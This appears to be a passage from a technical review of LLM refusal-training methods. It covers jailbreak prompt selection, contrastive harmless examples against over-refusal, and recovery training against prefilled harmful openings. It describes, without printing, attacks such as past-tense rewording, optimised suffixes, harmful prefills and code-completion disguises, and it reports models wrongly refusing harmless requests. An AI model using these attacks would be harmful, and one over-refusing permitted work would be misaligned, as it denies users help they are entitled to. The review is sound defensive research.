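If new forms need their own examples and a team can add only a few, it has to choose which ones. Attacks with different wording may affect the model in much the same way, so taking one from each published family of attacks may produce redundant examples. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations the prompts produced in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a two-dimensional plot of those activations, prompts from different families overlapped substantially.

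They therefore selected prompts that were far apart in the model's activations. After reducing the activations to 25 dimensions, which kept 73% of the variation, they repeatedly added the prompt i that was farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set S chosen so far:

next prompt = argmaxᵢ minⱼ∈S ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

where z is a prompt's position in those 25 dimensions. They compared this with random selection of the same number of prompts, keeping the harmless examples the same, and counted explicit refusals on two tests of 2,000 adversarial requests each.

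| Adversarial prompts in training | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | Second test, selected | Second test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Selected prompts did better than random ones at every size tested, but by at most 37 refusals out of 2,000, or less than two percentage points. For independent samples, the standard error of such a difference is about 27 refusals, so no single comparison is convincing. The consistency across sizes is more encouraging, although all the comparisons use the same test requests. The number of examples mattered far more than how they were chosen. On WildJailbreak, 80 selected prompts did as well as 90 random ones.

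The experiment compared Kang and colleagues' method only with choosing prompts at random, so it doesn't support their claim that the method is better than choosing prompts for textual diversity. A better test for dataset builders would compare the method with choosing an equal number of prompts from each attack family, which many people would do by default.

### Coverage of a known gap and transfer to an unknown one

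In 2023, Wei and colleagues cast doubt on whether targeted training is enough. They tried new attacks on 32 harmful requests drawn or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, which had informed the models' training. Attacks based on their theory succeeded on all 32, against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Training a model to refuse a request evidently didn't make it refuse that request in every form. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise attackers can use abilities that the safety training doesn't cover.

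Later results support that conclusion for new attacks but show that training against a specific attack does work against that attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared past-tense questions with an older attack that appends a string of optimised characters to the request. With the same judge, the older attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two models, it did not protect against past-tense questions, which were not yet a known attack and whose success rate rose from 47% to 65%.

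It helps to give the two effects separate numbers. Coverage is the improvement on new requests of a kind that is in the training data. Transfer is the improvement on a kind that isn't. For a kind of request j, let a₀ be the ASR with no safety data, a₋ⱼ the ASR when the training data contains every kind except j, and aⱼ the ASR when it contains j as well. The share of the possible improvement that comes from transfer is then

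(a₀ − a₋ⱼ) / (a₀ − aⱼ)

In the WildJailbreak results, training on direct requests lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on adversarial requests from 71.0% to 57.5%, while training on everything lowered it to 1.7%. Training on direct requests therefore achieved about 19% of the full reduction (13.5 of 69.3 points). For ASR on direct requests, training on adversarial ones achieved about 68% of the full reduction (38.3 of 56.0 points). Both shares are approximate because the full training set was also larger. They suggest that if a builder has to choose between adding direct requests and adding adversarial ones, the adversarial ones will do more to lower ASR on the other kind, although they can't replace direct requests in training.

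The same calculation with refusal rates gives about −9% for the vision model on direct harm, when safety data in words has to transfer to coordinates. The past-tense study does not measure transfer, because every wording in its test of the repair was already in the training data.

How much a low transfer share matters depends on who sends the requests. Suppose a model meets 20 equally common kinds of harmful request and has an ASR of 1% on 19 of them and 80% on the one that its training data lacks. The average ASR is about 5%, which is a large improvement if most people who make harmful requests try only once. But someone who tries all 20 kinds has at least an 80% chance of succeeding with one of them.

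## Adding harmless requests that share the same cues

In the toy calculation of how a cue becomes a rule, adding harmless prompts that contained the cue made the rule much less accurate, while adding harmful prompts from the same source made no difference. Dataset builders can also write these contrastive benign examples without knowing what the cue is, because a harmless version of an existing harmful prompt can keep all its cues, including those nobody has noticed. They would have to know the cue to write harmful prompts that lack it.

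General chat helps much less, because it rarely contains the cues. Suppose the phrase "explain the steps to" appears in 50 of 250 harmful prompts and in one of every 2,000 general prompts. In a dataset with 22,000 general prompts, the phrase appears 61 times, and 50 of those prompts (82%) are paired with a refusal. Replacing the general prompts with one harmless version of each harmful prompt would lower that share to 50% using 250 harmless examples, while reaching 50% with general chat would take 100,000.

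### Taking the harm out of a training prompt

Xue and colleagues make these examples from the harmful prompts already in the training set:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful prompt.
2. It rewrites the prompt, changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. GPT-4o then receives the rewritten prompt as an ordinary request. If it doesn't help, the process starts again with a different random seed.
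4. The builder pairs the rewritten prompt with a helpful answer.

The stripped version of the filing-cabinet request asks how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely". It keeps the opening, the cabinet, the documents and the office.

These leftovers were enough to cause refusals. Xue and colleagues started with an existing version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to comply with almost anything, and it refused 3.63% of the stripped prompts. After they trained it on refusals mixed with general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, it refused 71.37%. It still refused 45.38% of looser rewrites, in which GPT-4o could drop any detail. The cabinet prompt, for example, became a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

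The remedy replaced the Alpaca data, about 22,000 examples, with 248 stripped prompts and helpful answers. In the table, GSM-8K contains grade-school math problems, Koala ordinary chat requests, OR-Bench-Hard harmless requests that look harmful, and SORRY-Bench harmful requests.

| Training | Harmless data | GSM-8K refused | Koala refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | SORRY-Bench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
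| None | None | 0% | 5.00% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
| Fine-tuning | Alpaca | 95.75% | 57.22% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| Fine-tuning | Stripped prompts | 0.99% | 21.11% | 59.21% | 7.95% |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 0% | 6.67% | 98.48% | 8.22% |
| Reinforcement learning | Stripped prompts | 0% | 4.44% | 57.09% | 25.33% |

The model fine-tuned with Alpaca had the lowest attack success rate, but it refused harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts slightly more often than harmful SORRY-Bench ones, so it no longer distinguished between them. With the stripped prompts, it distinguished them better but still poorly, refusing about 92% of the harmful requests and 59% of the harmless ones.

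Xue and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model refused more often than the untrained model on all five harmless test sets, including 56% against 10% on the harmless half of JailbreakBench. This contradicts their claim that their data brings refusals below the untrained model's level. Their attack success rate for the stripped prompts may also be somewhat too high, because they scored answers by checking for refusal phrases.

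The Alpaca result is also unusually bad. Words from burglary requests probably don't explain why the model refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. It may have learned to answer requests in Alpaca's style and refuse everything else. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and that model refused only 41% of OR-Bench prompts. So part of the improvement from 22,000 examples to 248 is probably due to how badly the 22,000-example model performed.

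A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the match in wording matters. Xue and colleagues replaced the stripped prompts with rewrites that could each drop one entity, event or action. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, and ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 3.46%. With the loosest rewrites, the figures were 60.34% and 4.23%. Since the harmless examples all came from the same harmful prompts, neither a larger dataset nor a different source explains the change. The effect is surprisingly large for such small edits, though. In the cabinet example, the first rewrite only drops the word "legally".

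Developers who don't want to rewrite prompts can use a public dataset. *FalseReject* (2025) offers about 15,000 training examples that pair harmless but alarming prompts with helpful answers, across 44 safety-related categories. However, its prompts aren't tailored to the phrasing of a developer's own harmful prompts.

### Finding the words that a refusal depends on

Stripping a prompt keeps its cues but doesn't identify them. Liu and colleagues' method, DeShortcut-Align, first measures which words the refusal depends on, then builds harmless prompts around them. It is meant for reasoning models and also treats the chat template as a cue.

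Liu and colleagues arrived at this design by watching a model during ordinary reinforcement learning, which they divide into three phases. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model became more dependent on the template. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that the model was relying more on alarming words. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal had faded, so the model had little pressure to learn anything better. The phases are an interpretation of training curves, but they fit the account of simplicity bias.

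To find the words, the method takes a harmful prompt x that the model refuses and replaces one token at a time with a neutral mask. The token sensitivity score of token i is

TSS(i) = | (1/n) Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x₋ᵢ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ] |

where x₋ᵢ is the prompt with token i masked and y is the model's answer. The sum runs over the n tokens of the final refusal, while the reasoning before it stays fixed. If masking "unpublished" lowers the average log probability of the refusal's tokens from −0.2 to −1.1, the score is 0.9. The method averages the score over three versions of the chat template, because a token can look important in only one of them. In one example, "Imagine" scored very high when it was the first word of a bare prompt, but not when a template came before it.

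The score doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a word that carries the actual harm, since masking either can change the refusal. And because it uses the absolute value, a word that makes refusal less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. This is a limited problem because the score is used only to choose which words to reuse.

GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that contains the highest-scoring tokens, up to 15 of them and at most half of the prompt. Liu and colleagues instruct it to keep the length similar and suggest safe settings such as academic work, fiction, medicine or computer security. For a prompt seeking insider-trading information, the tokens included "unpublished", "reveal", "prices" and "sophisticated", and GPT-4o wrote a harmless request about presenting unpublished research on market dynamics at an academic conference. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, writes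 the helpful answers. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 harmful prompts and 627 of these harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on the smaller models used 400 harmful prompts and 220 harmless ones.

New prompts can't remove the dependence on the template, which surrounds harmful and harmless messages alike. The method therefore adds a consistency term to the loss. Let X be the full input and X′ the same input with the model's attention to the template tokens blocked. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a harmful prompt with safe answer y is

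−log π(y | X) − 0.5 log π(y | X′)

The second part trains the model to give the same refusal when the template is hidden. In reinforcement learning, a similar term applies only to answers a judge has scored as safe, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat harmful ones.

### Telling 150 pairs apart

Liu and colleagues used the same method to make a harmless counterpart for each of 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning and after DeShortcut-Align. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but also 94.67% of the harmless counterparts.

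The model refused 148 harmful prompts and 142 harmless ones. It answered only eight of the harmless twins, so it handled at most eight pairs (5.3%) correctly. A refused prompt from this test had a 51% chance (148 in 290) of being harmful, so a refusal gave almost no information about whether the prompt was harmful.

After DeShortcut-Align, the model refused 98.00% of the harmful prompts and 32.67% of their harmless twins. It handled both prompts correctly in 98 to 101 pairs, about two-thirds of the total. Harmful prompts accounted for 75% of its refusals.

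A model can also reduce over-refusal just by becoming less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates willingness from discrimination with the measure

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless twins)

where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. By this measure, discrimination rose from about 0.6 to 2.5. If the ordinary model had only become less willing to refuse, then by the time it refused 32.67% of the twins, it would have refused only about 56% of the harmful prompts. The calculation assumes normal curves of equal width, but 56% is so far from 98% that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact shape.

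The test favours the new model because GPT-4o wrote the twins in the same way as the training examples, so the model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's harmless prompts. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because over-refusal also fell on other harmless test sets, from 70% to 29% on XSTest, from 59% to 17% on OKTest and from 94% to 47% on prompts from FalseReject.

The table shows the effect of removing each part of the method in turn. It gives averages for the same model over three sets of harmful requests and these three harmless sets. Over-refusal includes helpful answers that add an unnecessary warning.

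| Reinforcement learning with | ASR, template present | ASR, template removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts only | 1.6% | 14.5% | 28.7% |
| Consistency term only | 0.7% | 3.4% | 70.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 6.6% | 31.0% |

The harmless prompts account for nearly all the reduction in over-refusal. Used alone, though, they more than doubled the ASR on prompts without the template. Alarming words no longer reliably marked a request as harmful, so the model seems to have relied more on another shortcut, the template. The training curves also show this shift, with template dependence rising sharply until the consistency term took effect.

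Liu and colleagues emphasise that the full method narrowed the gap between ASR with and without the template. For this model, the gap narrowed only because ASR rose with the template present; ASR without it was 6.6% both before and after. In the two other models they trained this way, ASR without the template did fall, from 12.1% to 8.7% and from 13.9% to 7.1%.

The sensitivity score's contribution is less clear. In supervised fine-tuning, harmless prompts built around randomly chosen words lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, while prompts built around high-scoring words lowered it to 28.0%. Random words gave about two-thirds of the reduction, but they raised ASR from 9.8% to 19.8%, compared with 14.1% for high-scoring words. Choosing words by score may therefore matter most for preserving refusals of harmful requests.

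### Separating the prompts before refusal training

Both methods add harmless prompts to the data that teaches refusal. Contrastive refinement, the method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, uses them in an earlier stage. The idea follows from the paper's finding that a training step on a toxic prompt strongly affects the model's response to harmless prompts that resemble it. If K(x′, x) measures how strongly a step on prompt x affects prompt x′, then under the paper's assumptions

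K(x′, x) ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + a small remainder

where h and h′ are the two prompts' activations at a middle layer, c is a constant and Q is a matrix that weights their similarity. Making the activations less similar lowers the limit on how far refusal can spread from one prompt to the other.

The first stage uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest that look toxic. A contrastive loss pulls together activations from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, with a stronger push for pairs that are still hard to separate. The layers after the chosen layer stay frozen. The second stage is ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

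The paper also put the same 250 harmless XSTest prompts directly into the fine-tuning data, with helpful answers. The table compares the two uses of these prompts. Each cell gives over-refusal on OR-Bench, then the share of unsafe answers to 938 toxic prompts.

| Model | No extra harmless prompts | Added to the fine-tuning data | Used contrastively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% / 28% | 31% / 23% | 17% / 19% |
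| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% / 5% | 47% / 5% | 29% / 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% / 7% | 41% / 9% | 15% / 9% |

Using the harmless prompts contrastively reduced over-refusal much more than adding them to the training data did. This held in all three models, with little change in unsafe answers for the two larger ones. But adding 250 prompts to 21,000 examples is a weak version of the second method. Models trained that way still refused 16–26% of the XSTest prompts they had just been trained to answer. The prompts also came from a different source than the toxic ones and weren't written to match them. Adding 1,000 harmless prompts, each written to match a toxic one, might have worked much better.

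Using two sources also creates a risk for the contrastive stage, in which the model could learn to separate the datasets by style. The improvement on OR-Bench, which comes from neither source, suggests that the model learned more than style differences. Llama-3-8B lost some general ability, with accuracy falling from 56% to 51% on hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another question-answering test.

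### A boundary inside one topic

Sometimes the harmful and harmless requests are about the same topic. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, consider a system that should refuse to write political propaganda but answer factual questions about the same events. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful political prompts alone, and its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest, which is mostly unrelated to politics, also rose, from 2% to 74%.

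Their remedy, boundary-aware self-distillation, takes its training answers from the model itself. When instructed to refuse, the model writes refusals to the harmful prompts, and a guard model checks them. On harmless prompts, training penalises the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's, which discourages changes in how the model responds to them. This works only if the original model handles such prompts well, because any over-refusal it already has will remain.

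A generator starts from a harmful prompt and writes two prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In a pair about Australia's border force and its refugee policy, the harmless prompt asks what role the force played, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals of harmless prompts in 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The share of pairs in which the model answered the harmless prompt and refused the harmful one therefore rose from between 59% and 67% to between 84% and 88%.

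A second comparison used checked answers to the harmless prompts, a longer training run and two models.

| Model | Political pairs in training | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

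Training on harmless political prompts almost eliminated Qwen3-8B's over-refusal on politics but did not reduce it on XSTest. The model learned which political requests to refuse, but this did not transfer to other topics. Reducing over-refusal on all topics therefore requires matched harmless examples for every topic in the refusal data.

Two other kinds of harmless data did reduce over-refusal on XSTest. Replacing another model's answers to general prompts with Qwen3-8B's own checked answers lowered it from 15.20% to 5.20%. This changed both the source of the answers and whether they were checked, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The other kind was a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The set has 18 types of prompt, but four of them (words with two meanings, figures of speech, harmless targets and safe settings) make up 71% of it. XSTest uses the same four categories,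 so part of that improvement comes from training on the kinds of prompt in the test.

### How many refusals matched data costs

Adding matched harmless data usually raises the attack success rate a little. Training the model to answer a harmless request also makes it somewhat more likely to answer the nearly identical harmful one. Weakening a cue also loses the correct refusals that depended on it, as happened with guard models.

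One way to compare the methods is to count how many more harmless requests a model answers for each additional harmful one, assuming it receives equal numbers of both. This ratio is about 6 for Xue and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, using OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench, but only 2.4 with reinforcement learning, because ASR rose by 17 points. It is about 7 for López-Ávila and colleagues' held-out political pairs and about 15 for Liu and colleagues' 7B model. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but they show that the ratio varies.

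Most systems probably receive many more harmless look-alikes than harmful requests, which makes the trade-off more attractive. But wrongly answering a request about a weapon matters more than wrongly answering one about a filing cabinet, so a team can reasonably use fewer look-alikes in the most dangerous topics and accept more over-refusal there.

Random variation between training runs may also explain some of the drop in refusals of harmful requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three training recipes with a second random seed, refusals on the harmful side of the pairs differed by up to 3.1 points, only slightly less than the 4.16-point drop. The drop is probably real, because refusals on that side also fell in both models of the second comparison.

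The same trade-off appears between models from different developers. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) tested four models on 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest safe prompts (3.9%) but only 81.3% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the most of both, including about 91% of the unsafe prompts. However, matched data doesn't always raise ASR. In reinforcement learning, DeShortcut-Align reduced average ASR from 7.3% to 2.3% on three kinds of jailbreak absent from training, though the consistency term may explain much of the reduction.

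### What the generating model brings with it

In all these pipelines except contrastive refinement, a language model writes the harmless prompts, and it makes mistakes. A human expert agreed that 98.67% of Liu and colleagues' harmless prompts were harmless, but a few harmful requests with helpful answers can still end up in the training data. Prompts can also contain factual errors. One harmless question from López-Ávila and colleagues' test pairs asks about Pakistan's constitutional problems after a 2019 military coup that never happened. Training on a helpful answer to such a question would teach a model to accept a false premise.

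The checks can also remove the most useful examples. Xue and colleagues keep a stripped prompt only if GPT-4o is willing to answer it, so harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrongly refuses never reach the training set. The new model then learns GPT-4o's boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, including its errors. López-Ávila and colleagues found a larger version of this problem with harmful prompts. When their model had one attempt at refusing each prompt, it produced no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of them, and dropping those prompts would have left out what may be the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced that share to 0.20%.

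The generator can also add new cues. The stripped cabinet prompt gained the words "legally and securely". If many stripped prompts contain "legally" and no harmful ones do, the model can learn to answer whenever that word appears. The settings suggested in DeShortcut-Align carry a similar risk. A model that has been trained on academic and fictional framing only in harmless prompts may answer any request framed that way, and harmful requests are commonly disguised with such framing.

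*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, warns that synthetic prompts are often more uniform in grammar and more explicit than what people write. If the harmful prompts come from real users and the harmless ones from a generator, a model can tell them apart by style alone. HaloGuard's generator therefore starts from the style of a real prompt and writes the harmful request and its harmless version in a single step, with the same tone and vocabulary. The pipeline also corrects for length, because generated prompts tend to be longer than requested.

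Counterfactual data augmentation, which makes small edits to an example so that its correct label changes, had mixed results on earlier language models, which is another reason for caution. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Edited examples helped no more than a similar number of new ones, and they could make models less robust on difficult cases. One reason, according to Joshi and He (2021) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that a model learns to use the features that the edits change but may neglect other reliable ones. The edits can even strengthen existing false correlations. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, showed that the method can also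 fail when a generator fills in the most likely context. If GPT-4o nearly always puts "exploit" into a question about computer security, the model learns that one safe use of the word, not the general point that the word alone doesn't make a request harmful.

These studies trained classifiers, not models that refuse, but they suggest varying which part of the request makes it harmful. If every pair changes only the verb, from "steal" to "retrieve", the model can learn to check only the verb. Some of Yuan and colleagues' pairs keep the verb and change its target, so a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights becomes one about strangling a person. Other pairs could change the purpose or whether the owner has agreed.

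The reassuring words that the generator uses in harmless prompts also need to appear in harmful ones. For the filing cabinet, the training data could include a request to "securely" remove a colleague's documents before the colleague finds out, paired with a refusal. A builder can find such words by calculating local mutual information for the harmless label as well as the harmful one. People or a different generator should write the test twins, so that a model can't pass by recognising the style of its training data.

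## Training refusals that begin partway through an answer

Adding more requests to a refusal dataset, whether harmful or harmless, still leaves every refusal starting at the first token of the answer. Recovery examples instead place the refusal after a harmful opening.

### Building a recovery example

Qi and colleagues start from triplets, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They keep the first k tokens of the harmful answer and put the refusal straight after them. For the filing-cabinet request, with a placeholder for the harmful text, the answer would look like this:

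*Step 1: [the first few words of burglary instructions] I cannot fulfill your request.*

The join has no transition and can fall in the middle of a sentence. Training then lowers the average of

−0.2 log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − 0.8 log π(y′ | x′)

where x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ its answer. Half the time k is 0, which gives a normal refusal example. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only as context for the refusal, so the loss never rewards the model for writing them. Anyone who copies the method has to preserve this detail, because a loss over the whole answer would also teach the model to open harmfully.

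The dataset had only 256 triplets. Qi and colleagues generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful answers with a copy they had jailbroken by fine-tuning. They took ordinary instructions from Alpaca and paired them with the model's original answers to preserve its normal behaviour. Each batch held 16 triplets and 64 ordinary examples, which gives the weight of 0.2. Over ten passes, the model would be trained on about 1,280 harmful openings, or about 13 of each length.

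This procedure varies where the refusal begins, not the topics. Collecting more data in the usual way wouldn't have the same effect, since neither annotators nor aligned models normally produce answers that switch to a refusal partway through. If one did appear, a reviewer would probably delete it as broken text.

### What 256 triplets changed

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. They supplied harmful openings, added to prompts a string of characters optimised to make an affirmative opening likely, and searched over sampling settings, keeping the most harmful answer they found.

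| Test | Requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful opening tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful opening tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful opening tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful opening tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
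| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training requests didn't overlap with the test requests, and a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the harmful openings in the test. So the model had learned more than how to interrupt 256 particular answers. Divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

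The improvement on optimised prompts makes sense because those prompts are designed only to get the answer started, and the trained model can still refuse after that. But nearly a fifth of the attacks still worked, and Qi and colleagues warn that attacks designed around the defence might do better. The size of the improvement is uncertain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports that the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 1.6% for the same model and method. The standard deviation before the training was 42.9 points, and the search for an effective string sometimes fails completely. Qi and colleagues reported the three most successful of ten searches, which is a harder test.

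The before-and-after comparison does not control for the extra refusal training itself. Lyu and colleagues added that control by training the same Llama-2 model on Qi and colleagues' triplets in two ways, with the refusal either at the first token or after 50 harmful tokens. After a 25-token harmful opening, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the first version and 3.8% for the second. Both training sets contained the same requests and refusals, so the position of the refusal explains the difference.

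### Harmful text in other places

Qi and colleagues tested only openings within the trained range of 1 to 100 tokens. Models find it harder to recover from openings longer than those used in training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which always trained on 50 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 4.2% after 50 harmful tokens but 20.6% after 75. Llama-2's ASR rose less, from 9.0% to 13.2%. Both models did better at 25 tokens, also an untrained length, than at 50, so they had learned to recover from short harmful passages and hadn't just memorised one position.

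Zhang and colleagues argue that deeper training of this kind "merely pushes the failure point deeper", and their 500-token tests on a recovery-trained Gemma model support this claim. They propose a remedy that needs no training, in which software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn while the model is writing. This often makes the model stop and refuse. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. A company can do this on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the step.

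The harmful text doesn't have to come first, either. Lyu and colleagues' attack inserts it at a random point in a refusal, and they also trained a version of the model on such cases. For each triplet, they tried the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer at 32 random points in the refusal and chose the point with the highest score

(1/T) log π(next T harmful tokens) − maxᵣ (1/|r|) log π(r)

The first term measures how readily the model continues the harmful answer, and the second measures how readily it starts the most likely of four stock refusals. Training then taught the model to refuse from the point where it most favored continuing over refusing. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2 with 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

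| Harmful text in training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| At the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings gave about 79% of the possible improvement on 25-token insertions, while training on insertions gave about 96% of the possible improvement on 25-token openings. Training at varied positions therefore transferred better than training at a fixed one, although some of the advantage may come from choosing the hardest of 32 points. The comparison also probably makes ordinary recovery examples look somewhat worse than they are, because the fixed 50-token openings were less varied than those in Qi and colleagues' original recipe.

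The result on insertions held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. But in Gemma, the attack success rate after a 25-token opening was 13.8% with training on insertions and 7.1% with training on openings. Training on both would be sensible, though Lyu and colleagues only tested them separately.

### Attacks that change the request

Recovery examples help much less against attacks that use unfamiliar requests. Xie and colleagues trained four models on the same refusal data with and without harmful openings. Adding the openings lowered ASR for optimised prompts in all four models, including from 62% to 50% in Llama-3-8B and from 40% to 2% in Gemma-7B. For requests disguised as code to complete, however, ASR fell from 58.8% to 46.7% in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 73.9% in Gemma-7B and rose from 77.5% to 92.5% in Mistral-7B.

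A harmful code completion starts as ordinary code and becomes harmful only later, so being able to refuse partway through should help. But the model first has to recognise harm in a form missing from its refusal data, and placing refusals later in the training answers doesn't add examples of that form.

### A chance to refuse at every token

A recovery example teaches only one switch from harm to refusal, at token k. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, use the rest of the harmful answer as well. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), minimises

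−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term is a recovery example in which k can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in that answer. A 300-token harmful answer therefore gives the model 300 chances to learn to switch to a refusal, with no extra data.

The researchers trained base models, rather than models that already refused, on 60,000 general examples and 3,000 harmful requests. The table shows what each term contributed in Llama-3-70B. In the second test, another model repeatedly rewrites the request. In the last test, the request has no chat template and is worded as a statement for the model to complete.

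| Training | ASR, code completion | ASR, rewritten requests | ASR, cipher role-play | ASR, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 95.0% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 78.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The recovery examples alone helped greatly when the template was missing but not with code or rewritten requests, much as in Xie and colleagues' results. The second term helped with all four. Including harmful answers in training doesn't explain this by itself, because preference training on the same safe and harmful answers didn't reduce the attack success rate on code.

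A model that refuses late may already have given the user what they asked for, or most of it. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, counting any harmful step as a failure, and found that DeRTa nearly always refused before giving one. The models wrote their own openings in these tests, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker supplies a harmful opening.

### Over-refusal after recovery training

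DeRTa also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training to 64.0%, while average ASR over six attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, about the same as with ordinary training, and raised ASR only to 13.2%. But over-refusal was then tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, so the fix may work less well on harmless requests from other sources.

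The effect of plain recovery examples on over-refusal varies between models. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, adding harmful openings lowered over-refusal from 39.5% to 20.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 51.0% to 43.0% in Llama-2-7B, but raised it from 33.0% to 36.0% in Mistral-7B and from 20.0% to 28.5% in Gemma-7B. The test had only 200 prompts, so the increase in Mistral could easily be due to chance. All these models had also trained on some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and over-refusal might have been worse without them.

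Recovery examples can also teach a model to refuse whenever the text so far looks odd, if every answer that changes course in the training data ends in a refusal. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to counter this in models that reason before answering. Half of the training examples begin with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful, so the model has to recover by refusing, and too cautious when the request is harmless, so the model has to recover by helping. Because a bad start no longer predicts a refusal, the model has to base its decision on the request.

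The method generates unsafe openings the same way for training and testing. Each has a fixed first sentence followed by 100 tokens from a small model. A good score shows that the trained model can recover from openings of that kind, but openings that are longer or come from a different writer would better test whether the skill transfers.

### Disrupting the model's internal state

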